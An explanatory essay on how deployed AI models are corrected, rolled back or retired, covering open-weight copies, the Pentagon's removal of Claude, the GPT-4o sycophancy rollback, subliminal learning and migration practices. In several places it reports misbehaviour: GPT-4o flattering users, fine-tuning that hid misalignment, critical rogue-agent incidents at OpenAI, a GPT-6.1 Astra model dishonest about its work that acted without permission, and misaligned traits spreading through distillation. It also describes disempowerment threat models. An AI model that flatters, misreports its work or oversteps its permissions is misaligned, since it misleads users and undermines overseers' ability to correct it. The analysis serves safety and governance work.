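Faulty updates can also spread quickly. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The update contained no AI model, but it had passed an automatic check that had a bug, and CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once.

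Whether a review is worth the wait depends on how often updates are faulty and how soon anyone would notice. Suppose nine updates in ten help a screening program find 10 more cancers a month, and a review takes three months. The delay then leads to an average of 27 missed cancers per update. Suppose also that the tenth update is faulty and would miss 500 cancers before anyone noticed. A review that always catches it prevents an average of 50 missed cancers per update, more than the delay causes. If hospitals would notice after 100 missed cancers, the review prevents an average of only 10, so it does more harm than good. Good monitoring after release can therefore justify a shorter review before it. But missed cancers are hard to notice because the program gives no warning when it misses one.

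### Copies that nobody can call back

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no list of who downloaded them and no way to switch the copies off. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, an open-weight language model, and removed it within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already copied it and put it back online, so even this quick removal did not take the model out of circulation.

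A developer has a few options, but none reaches every copy of the model. Releasing a better version helps only the people who install it and does nothing for versions others have fine-tuned from the old one. Taking the model off a hosting site stops new downloads from that address. When the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the site Hugging Face in August 2024, programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, but anyone with a saved copy could keep using it, and other users soon uploaded replacements.

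Licences can give a developer legal power over copies, but how much power varies a lot between licences. Microsoft's researchers had released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" permission. Meta's licence for its Llama models lets the company end the agreement with a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the model. To enforce this, Meta would have to find the user and perhaps go to court, which is practical against a large company but not against thousands of anonymous people. If a licence ends only when a user breaks its terms, the developer also can't use it to recall a model from users who have kept to them.

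Old open models can stay in use for a long time. Google published BERT, a model that analyses text, in 2018, and Hugging Face still recorded tens of millions of downloads a month in 2025. That figure overstates the number of users, since automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, but it also leaves out everyone who downloaded the model once and kept it. By contrast, hardly any hosted model from a commercial provider has stayed available for three years.

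Models stored on phones, cars and other devices are often easier to correct than downloaded copies, because the manufacturer may have kept a way to update them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over weaknesses in the safeguards of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and issued the fix as an over-the-air software update. Such updates work only if the device is connected, the owner accepts the update and the hardware can run the new version.

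A developer can also be unable to change or retire a commercial model after supplying it to a customer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security work. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or its contractors, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what people asked it. The contract banned some uses, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the ban. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before approving it for use.

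A military customer that distrusts its supplier will want a model that the supplier can't change after deployment. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could do this, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company not to change a model secretly before delivery. A supplier that can't change a deployed model also can't repair or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

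### The order to stop using Claude

Michael's memo was part of a dispute that led to the largest known removal of an AI model from an institution. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

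On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave six months to agencies such as the Pentagon, where the technology was already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS News. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1.

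Civilian agencies acted quickly, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California lists steps by about a dozen of them, most taken within a week. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and by the end of the following week the Treasury no longer had any Anthropic models on its systems. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so at least some officials were working out what relied on Claude after being ordered to drop it. Anthropic also had an incomplete view. According to FedScoop, its head of public sector knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or use, and of ten more that had contracts or used its tools through other companies.

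Contractors had a harder time deciding what the order covered. One moved its work for the FDA from Claude to a competitor. Trade associations told the court that their members didn't know what to do about products containing work Claude had helped produce. A company can replace the model behind a product in a few weeks, but code the old model wrote stays in the product until someone rewrites it.

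The courts changed who had to remove Claude but did not require anyone to keep it. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the orders. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to change supplier, and Fortune (2026) quotes her remark that it "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and that case went to an appeals court in Washington. In April the appeals court refused to suspend that designation, citing "an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously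 the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin, however, had found that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American, but moving the work to a substitute took much longer. Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and helping select targets, used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

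On September 10, nine days after the 180 days ran out, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he expected to finish by the end of the month and said the Maven work had moved "months ago". By October 5 the BBC had learned that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's tools, according to its report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was a little over seven months after the order and more than a month past the deadline. Nobody has explained the delay, a point made in the full headline of Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). Testing each new model for classified use probably caused some of it.

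This is fairly strong evidence that a large institution can replace a model it has built into important work. By Michael's own account the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and it replaced that model within about seven months, during a conflict. Maven, which looks like the hardest part to move, was not the last. The agencies that could stop in a day seem mostly to have cut off staff access to a chatbot or a coding tool, while the Pentagon had to rebuild systems that other systems relied on.

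A presidential order, rival companies eager for the work, and a large budget also made this switch easier. A hospital group or a city government would have none of these. Neither the cost of the switch nor any measure of what got worse is public. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster, but Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to say so. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on those systems, such as having no way to build AI agents, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models were worse.

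The government also allowed agencies to use an Anthropic model that had no obvious substitute. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. The court's August order cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it around then, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude. If those reports are right, officials enforced the ban most firmly where another company could supply a replacement.

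The Pentagon never tried to do the work without AI. It went from one main supplier to several, which makes it easier to drop any one of them, and kept expanding its use of AI. Another official told Vincent that people on the official's own team must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office.

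## Correcting misaligned behaviour after deployment

The Pentagon dropped Claude over its terms of use, not because the model had misbehaved. But a provider may also discover misaligned behaviour in a deployed model, meaning behaviour that its developers and users did not intend and that isn't simply a lack of ability. It can then try several milder options before removing the model. Customers' dependence hinders some of these much more than others.

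### Corrections in order of disruption

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, argue that tests before release will miss some serious faults. Some appear only when a model interacts with other systems, and others arise when users find ways to make a released model more capable. They want providers to have restrictions ready to combine as the problem requires, such as blocking certain users, limiting the number of requests, filtering answers, banning high-stakes uses and shutting the model down. The table compares such restrictions with changes to the model itself. The times are rough estimates for hosted models.

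| Correction | Time to take effect | Whom it reaches | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions or filters | Minutes to hours | Instructions reach users of the provider's own app; filters can reach every customer | Legitimate requests that resemble the bad ones |
| Rollback | About a day | Everyone whose model name the provider can repoint | Anything that relied on the newer version |
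| Further training | Days to months | Alias customers on release; snapshot customers when they move | Answers that the old version got right |
| Replacement by another model | Weeks to six months | Everyone, by the retirement date | Prompts, code and fine-tuned versions |
| Withdrawal without a substitute | Minutes, if the provider gives no notice | Everyone | Every task that has no fallback |

A chatbot's system prompt is text that the provider places before every conversation. The provider can rewrite it in minutes, but businesses that use the model through the API write their own instructions and won't get the change. Filters can cover those businesses too, because they are separate programs that check requests or replies. The provider can add one without altering the weights, even for customers on a fixed snapshot. Neither method removes the fault from the model, so it will reappear wherever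 the instruction or the filter fails.

Customers' dependence on a model can limit even a mild correction. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company learns that people are running harmful networks of AI agents on its model, so it cuts the number of requests each customer may send per hour. It exempts pre-approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, and talks to other critical customers about fallback systems. These exemptions are sensible when the problem is misuse by somebody else, but if the fault were in the model itself, they would keep the faulty model running longest for the customers who depend on it most.

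Further training can hide a fault in a model instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In ordinary testing, the resulting model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. It still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight test questions when given a system prompt about coding, so a provider that ran only the ordinary test would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed.

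Replacing a model brings the same migration work and negative flips as any other retirement. Withdrawing it without a substitute is the easiest correction for the provider, which only has to stop answering requests, but the hardest on everyone else. It damages software that depends on the model and can also distress users. Wu cites a 2024 study by Banks of the shutdown of Soulmate AI, a companion chatbot, which found that some users treated the loss as a technical disappearance and others as a death.

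All of these corrections depend on the provider controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues say the restrictions they propose are largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

### Why a snapshot can preserve a fault

Suppose a hosted model answers a million requests a day, 600,000 through an alias and 400,000 through a fixed snapshot. The provider finds a fault, trains a repaired version, and points the alias at it. Requests through the alias get repaired answers the same day, but the snapshot customers keep the fault until they move or the provider retires the snapshot. If nobody moves early, the faulty version will answer another 72 million requests with 180 days' notice, or 24 million with 60 days' notice. Long notice helps customers migrate safely but also keeps the faulty version in use longer, which may be why OpenAI allows itself to shorten its notice periods for safety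 reasons.

Customers using a fixed snapshot could switch to the repaired model as soon as it is ready, but many probably wouldn't. *When the Model Retires* cites research by Robbes and colleagues on ordinary code libraries, which found that Java developers largely ignored warnings about outdated features and never updated most of the code that used them. Some customers would have a reason to stay, like the bank whose own correction would make the repaired model's estimates too high. Retiring the old snapshot breaks applications that depend on it, but it also stops the remaining customers from using the faulty model.

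Customers who use an alias run the opposite risk. Anything that can deliver a repair overnight can deliver a new fault just as quickly.

### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

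OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the update changed. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

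OpenAI's tests before release failed to detect the problem. The new version did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried it and liked it. That trial measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences, much the same reactions that the new signal had trained the model to produce, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went with the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

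OpenAI monitored early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, April 28, three days after the rollout finished, it began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

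The company therefore used the two mildest corrections in order, and the episode lasted less than a week. It also promised to treat faults such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress.

### If OpenAI had noticed a year later

Much of this success came from timing. OpenAI had replaced the previous version, which gave more balanced answers, only days earlier and could still run it. Hardly anyone could have built anything on the new version over a weekend, so returning to the old one caused users almost no disruption.

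A year later, OpenAI could still have changed the system prompt overnight, but rolling back the model would have been much less attractive. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, so going back that far would have meant losing a year of other improvements. Instead, the company would probably have had to train and test a repaired version while people continued to use the faulty one.

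Users would also have had time to get used to the flattery. The protests when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 suggest how strongly they might have objected. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI was introducing a new product and had not told users it was removing a dangerous fault. But a milder form of sycophancy can look much like the warmth those users valued. I expect a correction after a year would have taken longer and provoked more anger than the rollback, but would still have been possible, since OpenAI eventually retired the model.

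How quickly a provider notices a fault depends a lot on the kind of fault. Sycophancy showed up in ordinary conversations, but suppose a fault affects only one request in 10,000, and only one in 100 users who encounter it recognises and reports it. The provider then gets one report per million requests. A service with 10,000 requests a day would wait about 100 days for the first report, whereas one with 100 million a day would get 100 reports on the first day. A large user base therefore helps to expose faults, although it also makes them harder to correct.

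Users can't report a fault they can't see. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents of misbehaviour by its agents as critical, yet did not discover or disclose them until months later. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more time there is for dependence on the model to grow, which is the Collingridge dilemma applied to a single model.

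### The argument that dependence disables correction

Some researchers fear that dependence will eventually make AI impossible to correct or remove, even when people know that something is wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national security policy, describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace the others, which then follow. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need still more AI to keep up. Eventually, essential infrastructure and markets can't do without it, and people have lost the skills to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense losses, and write that "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive." Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would be no match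 for one that had it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that people might lose the power to remove AI systems, even if they were willing to accept the losses that removal would cause. The paper argues that economies and governments mostly serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grew rich from AI could use the money to influence politics in ways that protect them. Skills might also disappear before AI had replaced anyone, because few people will train for years for a job they expect a machine to take. People's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible even if no AI suddenly took over or deliberately sought power.

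In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an off switch works if people detect the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. They add that stopping one component doesn't necessarily stop the wider process. If a lending model has approved thousands of bad loans, for example, switching it off won't bring the money back. An organisation may also be legally and physically able to turn a system off but have no acceptable way to carry on without it. A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. Sienicki and Sienicki don't consider this dependence inevitable, because organisations can keep independent fallbacks, retain human expertise and rehearse the transition.

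These works describe how correction could fail but don't measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If a series of serious failures made organisations slow down, dependence on AI might never become complete.

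The argument is also mainly about AI as a whole. A provider that finds a fault usually has to change only one model, so the cost of removing AI from the economy is relevant only if every available model has the same fault.

### How well the argument fits hosted models

Providers replace hosted models often, which limits how long a fault in any one of them can last. Regular retirements also give customers practice at switching models, although Kim found that migration projects were late just as often the second time. However, a model that lasts only a few months may be retired before anyone understands its faults, and its successor may have different ones.

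Providers also have central control over most hosted models. OpenAI could return hundreds of millions of people to an earlier version in a day because it ran every copy, but nobody could have done this with IPv4. This doesn't apply to open-weight models or to systems such as Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot change after delivery. Even a provider with central control may not want to act.

Competition makes customers less dependent on any one model. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that companies that write their own software with AI's help can switch AI providers more cheaply than they can switch ordinary business software, because several providers offer comparable models and the companies keep their code. But competition can also discourage providers from correcting their models. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that pulls its model as a precaution may lose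 ground to less careful rivals. This risk grows as switching gets easier. Providers would reduce it by agreeing on when to withdraw a model.

An old model can also be the safer choice. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, summarised in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the new model was less lazy than its predecessor but wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

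In this case, keeping the existing model was the correct safety decision and had nothing to do with dependence. The decision also suggests that OpenAI had learned from April 2025, since deception was now enough to stop a release. People have studied an old model's faults and built protections around them, while a new model's faults may still be unknown. This is a good reason not to replace a model merely because it is old, but a much weaker reason to keep one with a serious known fault, especially if an earlier version without the fault is available.

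### When withdrawal is worth its cost

A simple model, purely illustrative, helps to separate the number of people who use an AI system from how much they depend on it. Suppose D people use a system that may have a serious fault. Let p be the chance that the fault causes serious harm, and h the harm to each user if it does. Let c be the value each user would lose if the system disappeared with nothing to replace it, and s the share of that value that a substitute restores. Withdrawing the system is worthwhile if

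p × h × D > c × (1 − s) × D

D appears on both sides and cancels out. The harm and the loss are both 100,000 times as large for a system with 100 million users as for one with 1,000, so the answer is the same for both systems, and scale alone doesn't prevent correction.

If p = 0.05, h = 200 and c = 40, with h and c in the same unit, the expected harm is 10 per user. Withdrawal is worthwhile if a substitute restores 90% of the value, because each user then loses only 4, but not if it restores only half, because each user then loses 20. For the same h and c, the table shows how likely serious harm must be before withdrawal makes sense.

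| Share of value restored (s) | Loss per user from withdrawal | Withdraw if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10% |
| 0 | 40 | 20% |

Withdrawing a system therefore requires stronger evidence of danger when its substitutes are poor. A 3% chance of serious harm is enough to justify withdrawal if there is a good substitute, but if there is none, even people who believe the chance is 15%, and so think the system is quite dangerous, should keep it running. People usually can't measure this chance to within a few percentage points, so much of the argument over a real withdrawal would be about the evidence.

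Scale starts to matter when users depend on one another. Suppose every 10 million users add 1 to each person's loss, because people also rely on shops, hospitals and employers that use the system. With s at 0.9, the loss per user is 4 plus 1 for every 10 million users, so withdrawal stops being worthwhile above 60 million users, when the loss exceeds the expected harm of 10. Substitutes can also run out. If rival providers have enough computers for only 10 million more people, and restore 90% of the value for them and none for anyone else, then a system with 20 million users has an average s of only 0.45. Each user would lose an average of 22 from withdrawal, even without the added loss from users depending on one another.

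Harm can also grow with scale. Sienicki and Sienicki note that organisations that share a model may make the same errors at once, which can do more damage than scattered mistakes. If the harm per user grew in proportion to the loss from withdrawal, size would again make no difference. Interdependence keeps a system in use only when the loss from withdrawing it grows faster than the harm from keeping it.

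The people who bear the harm may not be the ones who would lose the system. Suppose that, of the expected harm of 10 per user, 2 falls on users and 8 on people who never use the system. With s at 0.9, withdrawal is still worthwhile for the two groups together, but users compare a harm of 2 with a loss of 4 and will want to keep the system. A provider mostly weighs lost revenue against lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It might keep a harmful model because strangers suffer the harm, or retire a useful one because customers pay for the migration. Among hosted models, there are far more recorded examples of the second.

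The comparison so far considers only withdrawing the system or doing nothing, but milder corrections can be better than either. Suppose a filter causes each user a loss of 1 through refused requests and cuts the chance of harm from 5% to 1%. The remaining expected harm is 2, so the total loss is 3, less than the loss from withdrawal even with a good substitute. This favours trying a filter first, but it depends on the filter working as well as the provider believes. If the filter cuts the chance of harm only to 4%, the total loss is 9 and withdrawal is better.

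### Faults that pass to the successor

Withdrawing a system also does less good if its successor has the same fault. With s at 0.9, replacing the system avoids an expected harm of 10 at a cost of 4. If there is a 70% chance that the successor has the same fault, replacement avoids an expected harm of only 3, which is less than the cost. A successor could realistically have the same fault because developers often train new models on the output of old ones. OpenAI, for instance, says that it trains ChatGPT's models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models".

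A new model can inherit a fault by training on an older model's answers, for example by learning to flatter from flattering ones. Developers can also recreate the fault without using those answers, for example by training the new model on the same thumbs-up ratings as the old one.

Old behaviour can spread through published text as well. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality called Sydney. People posted the conversations and journalists wrote articles about them, and both became part of later models' training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, easily falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, but published text about a chatbot remains after the chatbot is withdrawn.

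A model can also inherit a trait from another model through training data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called "subliminal learning" that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of three-digit numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a "student" model on them without telling it anything about cats. The student becomes more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

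Cloud and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o, models in the GPT-4.1 family and a smaller Qwen model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned behaviour can pass to a student model in the same way. If so, a developer could remove every bad answer from an old model's output and still pass on the fault.

Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student began as the same model, a small enough step of training on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. They found no transfer between models that had started from different random numbers.

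Later experiments gave conflicting results about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small adapter, but not when they trained all of a model's parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of training with adapters. Even so, a developer could miss the inherited trait by testing with the wrong system prompt.

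Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the parameters of a model more than forty times smaller. They also tried many pairs of different models. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every student in a comparison group to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the median increase in those cases.

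| How teacher and student differed | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A preference can pass between different models, though usually much more weakly. There were exceptions, with increases of up to 61 points between models with different starting weights and data order. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models from different families. After training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for dogs, a Qwen model named dogs in 5.2% of its answers, down from 10.1%.

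Tang and colleagues also tested a newer training method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Developers increasingly use this method in the later stages of training. It transferred preferences more consistently and with less training, and a few hundred texts produced about 90% of the effect. Filtering the text gives limited protection because the teacher's probabilities can reveal its preference even when the text mentions no animal. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, the effect shrank sharply but did not disappear.

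These results suggest that a provider is most likely to keep the fault if it retrains the same base model on the faulty version's output. Starting from a newly trained base should reduce the risk, and so should moving to another company's model, unless that company also trained on the old model's output. Yet most customers whose model is retired move to the same provider's next one. The evidence is limited, because most of these experiments used small models and tested harmless preferences for animals.

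Developers may be able to find and remove an inherited trait without knowing in advance what it is. Most existing methods require that knowledge, so they are little help with a fault that nobody has noticed. Egan and colleagues propose using the old model to generate data for several unrelated tasks, then fine-tuning a separate copy of one base model on each set. Each task's skills change its copy differently, but an inherited trait should change all the copies in much the same way. The developer isolates that common change, exaggerates it to see how the model behaves, and subtracts it if the behaviour is unwanted. This worked for animal preferences on seven tasks, with almost no loss of performance.

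The method always finds some common change, so a person has to judge whether it is a fault. The method also assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks. Egan and colleagues think this is usually true, even of sycophancy. The events of April 2025 cast some doubt on this, because the user ratings that led GPT-4o to flatter people were also useful for identifying bad answers.

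## Ways to keep a model replaceable

A provider that finds a fault in a model has to move its customers off it, and the damage this does depends largely on how well the provider and its customers have prepared. Engineers know most of the useful precautions from ordinary software, but hardly anyone has measured how well they work for AI models. Some precautions help when the provider announces a retirement weeks or months ahead but are useless in an emergency, when the model has to stop the same day.

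### Notice, warnings and planned outages

Longer notice probably reduces breakage, although Kim's figures can't be used to estimate by how much. *When the Model Retires* argues that providers can give more notice because so few customers leave. But a provider that loses few customers after 60 days' notice also has little to gain from keeping an old model running for longer. Providers must also keep to the retirement date, because customers who have seen dates slip have good reason to put off migrating. A provider can make the same notice period more effective by closing the model to new customers on the first day, as Microsoft does, so that nobody else starts to build on it.

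Providers email retirement notices to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor who has left. Kim found several projects whose developers learned of a retirement from the error message, and suggests putting a warning in every API reply and in the logs kept by the provider's software libraries. The web has a standard field, Sunset, that gives the date when a service is likely to stop responding. These warnings reach the running program, but somebody still has to read them. Java developers largely ignored warnings about outdated features, so a warning that triggers an alert is likely to work better than a line in a log.

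A planned outage is harder to ignore than an announcement. The provider switches the old model off for a few hours, weeks before the real shutdown, and then switches it back on. GitHub used planned outages in 2021 before it stopped accepting account passwords for transferring code. Google has also used them on Chubby, an internal service that it meant to keep and that many other systems relied on. Chubby failed so rarely that engineers began to build as though it never would, so its operators took it down on purpose if it had gone too long without a failure.

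Kim's timings allow a rough estimate of how well planned outages would work for AI models. Of the migrations that came after shutdown, 27% came within a month and 55% within three months. If customers reacted to a planned outage as they do to a permanent shutdown, an outage one month before shutdown would cause about 27% of these late migrations to happen in time, and an outage three months before would raise that to about 55%. The true effect would be smaller, because the model comes back and some people will mistake the outage for a temporary fault.

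Short outages also miss some programs. One that runs once a day has only a 1 in 24 chance of running during a one-hour outage, and one that retries failed requests may hide a five-minute outage. A day-long outage would affect nearly every program, but it could do real harm in a hospital. A provider could reduce the harm by letting each customer choose the day.

### Keeping the previous version ready

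OpenAI was able to undo its sycophantic update in about a day because it still had the previous version and could run it. To be able to do this, a provider has to store the old weights together with the instructions, filters and software that went with them. It also needs enough machines to run the old version for all its users, and these are the main expense.

Releasing a new version gradually makes it easier to reverse. If a provider moves another 10% of requests to the new version each day and somebody notices a fault on the third day, only 30% of requests are affected and the old version still handles the rest. However, a gradual release does not protect against faults that take months to notice.

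Rollback also becomes less useful over time. Customers adapt their prompts to the new version, so returning to the old one causes new errors. Training the new version to agree with the old one would make switching easier in both directions, but it risks copying the old version's faults. Rollback doesn't help if the previous version has the same fault, or a worse one that the update was meant to fix.

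### Could a provider copy GREASE?

GREASE keeps web servers tolerant of change by sending them meaningless values. A model provider could similarly vary features of its output that customers should not rely on, such as the order of fields in JSON, the spacing between them, or whether "é" appears as itself or as a code. Software that depended on one form would then fail during development.

Google already does something like this in a library for the Go programming language that turns data into text. The library adds stray spaces so that programmers won't compare its output character by character. The pattern of spaces changes when someone rebuilds the program but not between runs, which avoids the intermittent failures that Benjamin warned about. A model provider could do the same by giving each customer one variant for a week at a time.

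For JSON, users would only have to pay for a few extra tokens and use a proper parser, which they should do anyway. This could be worthwhile, since nearly all of the decline in following instructions from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was in exact formatting.

The drawbacks grow quickly once the variation affects what people read. Suppose a provider let the typical answer length drift between 80 and 120 words from week to week. Customers would leave room for 120 words, which would help when a wordier model arrived. But a customer who changed a prompt and got longer answers couldn't tell whether the prompt was the cause. Varying the tone would annoy people like those who campaigned for GPT-4o.

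The technique also can't prevent the most important kind of dependence. TLS specifies how a server should handle a value it doesn't recognise, but nobody has written a rule for which differences in prose a reader must tolerate. A support team that uses a model to mark urgent tickets depends on the model's judgement, and a provider can't vary that judgement without sometimes making it worse.

### Names, errors and automatic checks

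Customers can make switching easier by keeping the model's name in a settings file. In 26% of the migrations Kim examined, programmers had to change the name in three or more files, and they could easily have missed one. With a single setting, most of these migrations would have been a one-line change. The setting doesn't help if the new model rejects other parameters in the request, and 7.5% of the commit messages mentioned changes to such parameters.

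Making a model easy to replace does not ensure that people replace it on time. Projects that sent their requests through a layer that could switch between models needed only small changes, but 70% of those changes still came after the shutdown, compared with 72% for projects without such a layer. Kim therefore proposes an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the providers' retirement lists and blocks new releases as the retirement date approaches. Kim believes this would have prevented most of the late migrations, but that is untested. The check would also have to run on a schedule to help programs that nobody has updated for a year.

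A program should also make failures visible. If its model is gone, it should tell the user that the feature is unavailable and alert the program's maintainer. The dog-breed program that returned "Golden Retriever" every time did neither. A program can still switch to another model automatically, as long as it records the switch.

### Verint's move from Claude 3 Haiku

A regression suite is a set of test cases that a customer reruns whenever something changes. It can reveal negative flips if the customer compares the old and new models case by case as well as in total. Few projects seem to have one, and only 11% of the migrations in Kim's study added any code that checks a result.

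Verint, a New York company that sells call-centre software, tested its replacements much more thoroughly. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that call-centre staff use while helping customers. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. The model receives a question and relevant documents, and it either answers from the documents or replies that it doesn't know. Verint prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer, as long as the model doesn't give that reply too often.

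Verint began with eleven models that had passed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability. The service needs replies in XML, a structured text format. Verint dropped two open-weight OpenAI models because they could not produce XML reliably. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until Verint added examples of the correct format to the prompt.

To compare correctness, Verint needed an automatic grader and an estimate of how often the grader was wrong. Three people judged 146 answers, and Verint compared their verdicts with those of five automatic graders. The best one used Claude Sonnet 4 to check each answer against the full source documents. On Verint's own test questions, this grader passed 37 of the 40 answers that people had judged correct, but also 5 of the 14 they had judged wrong.

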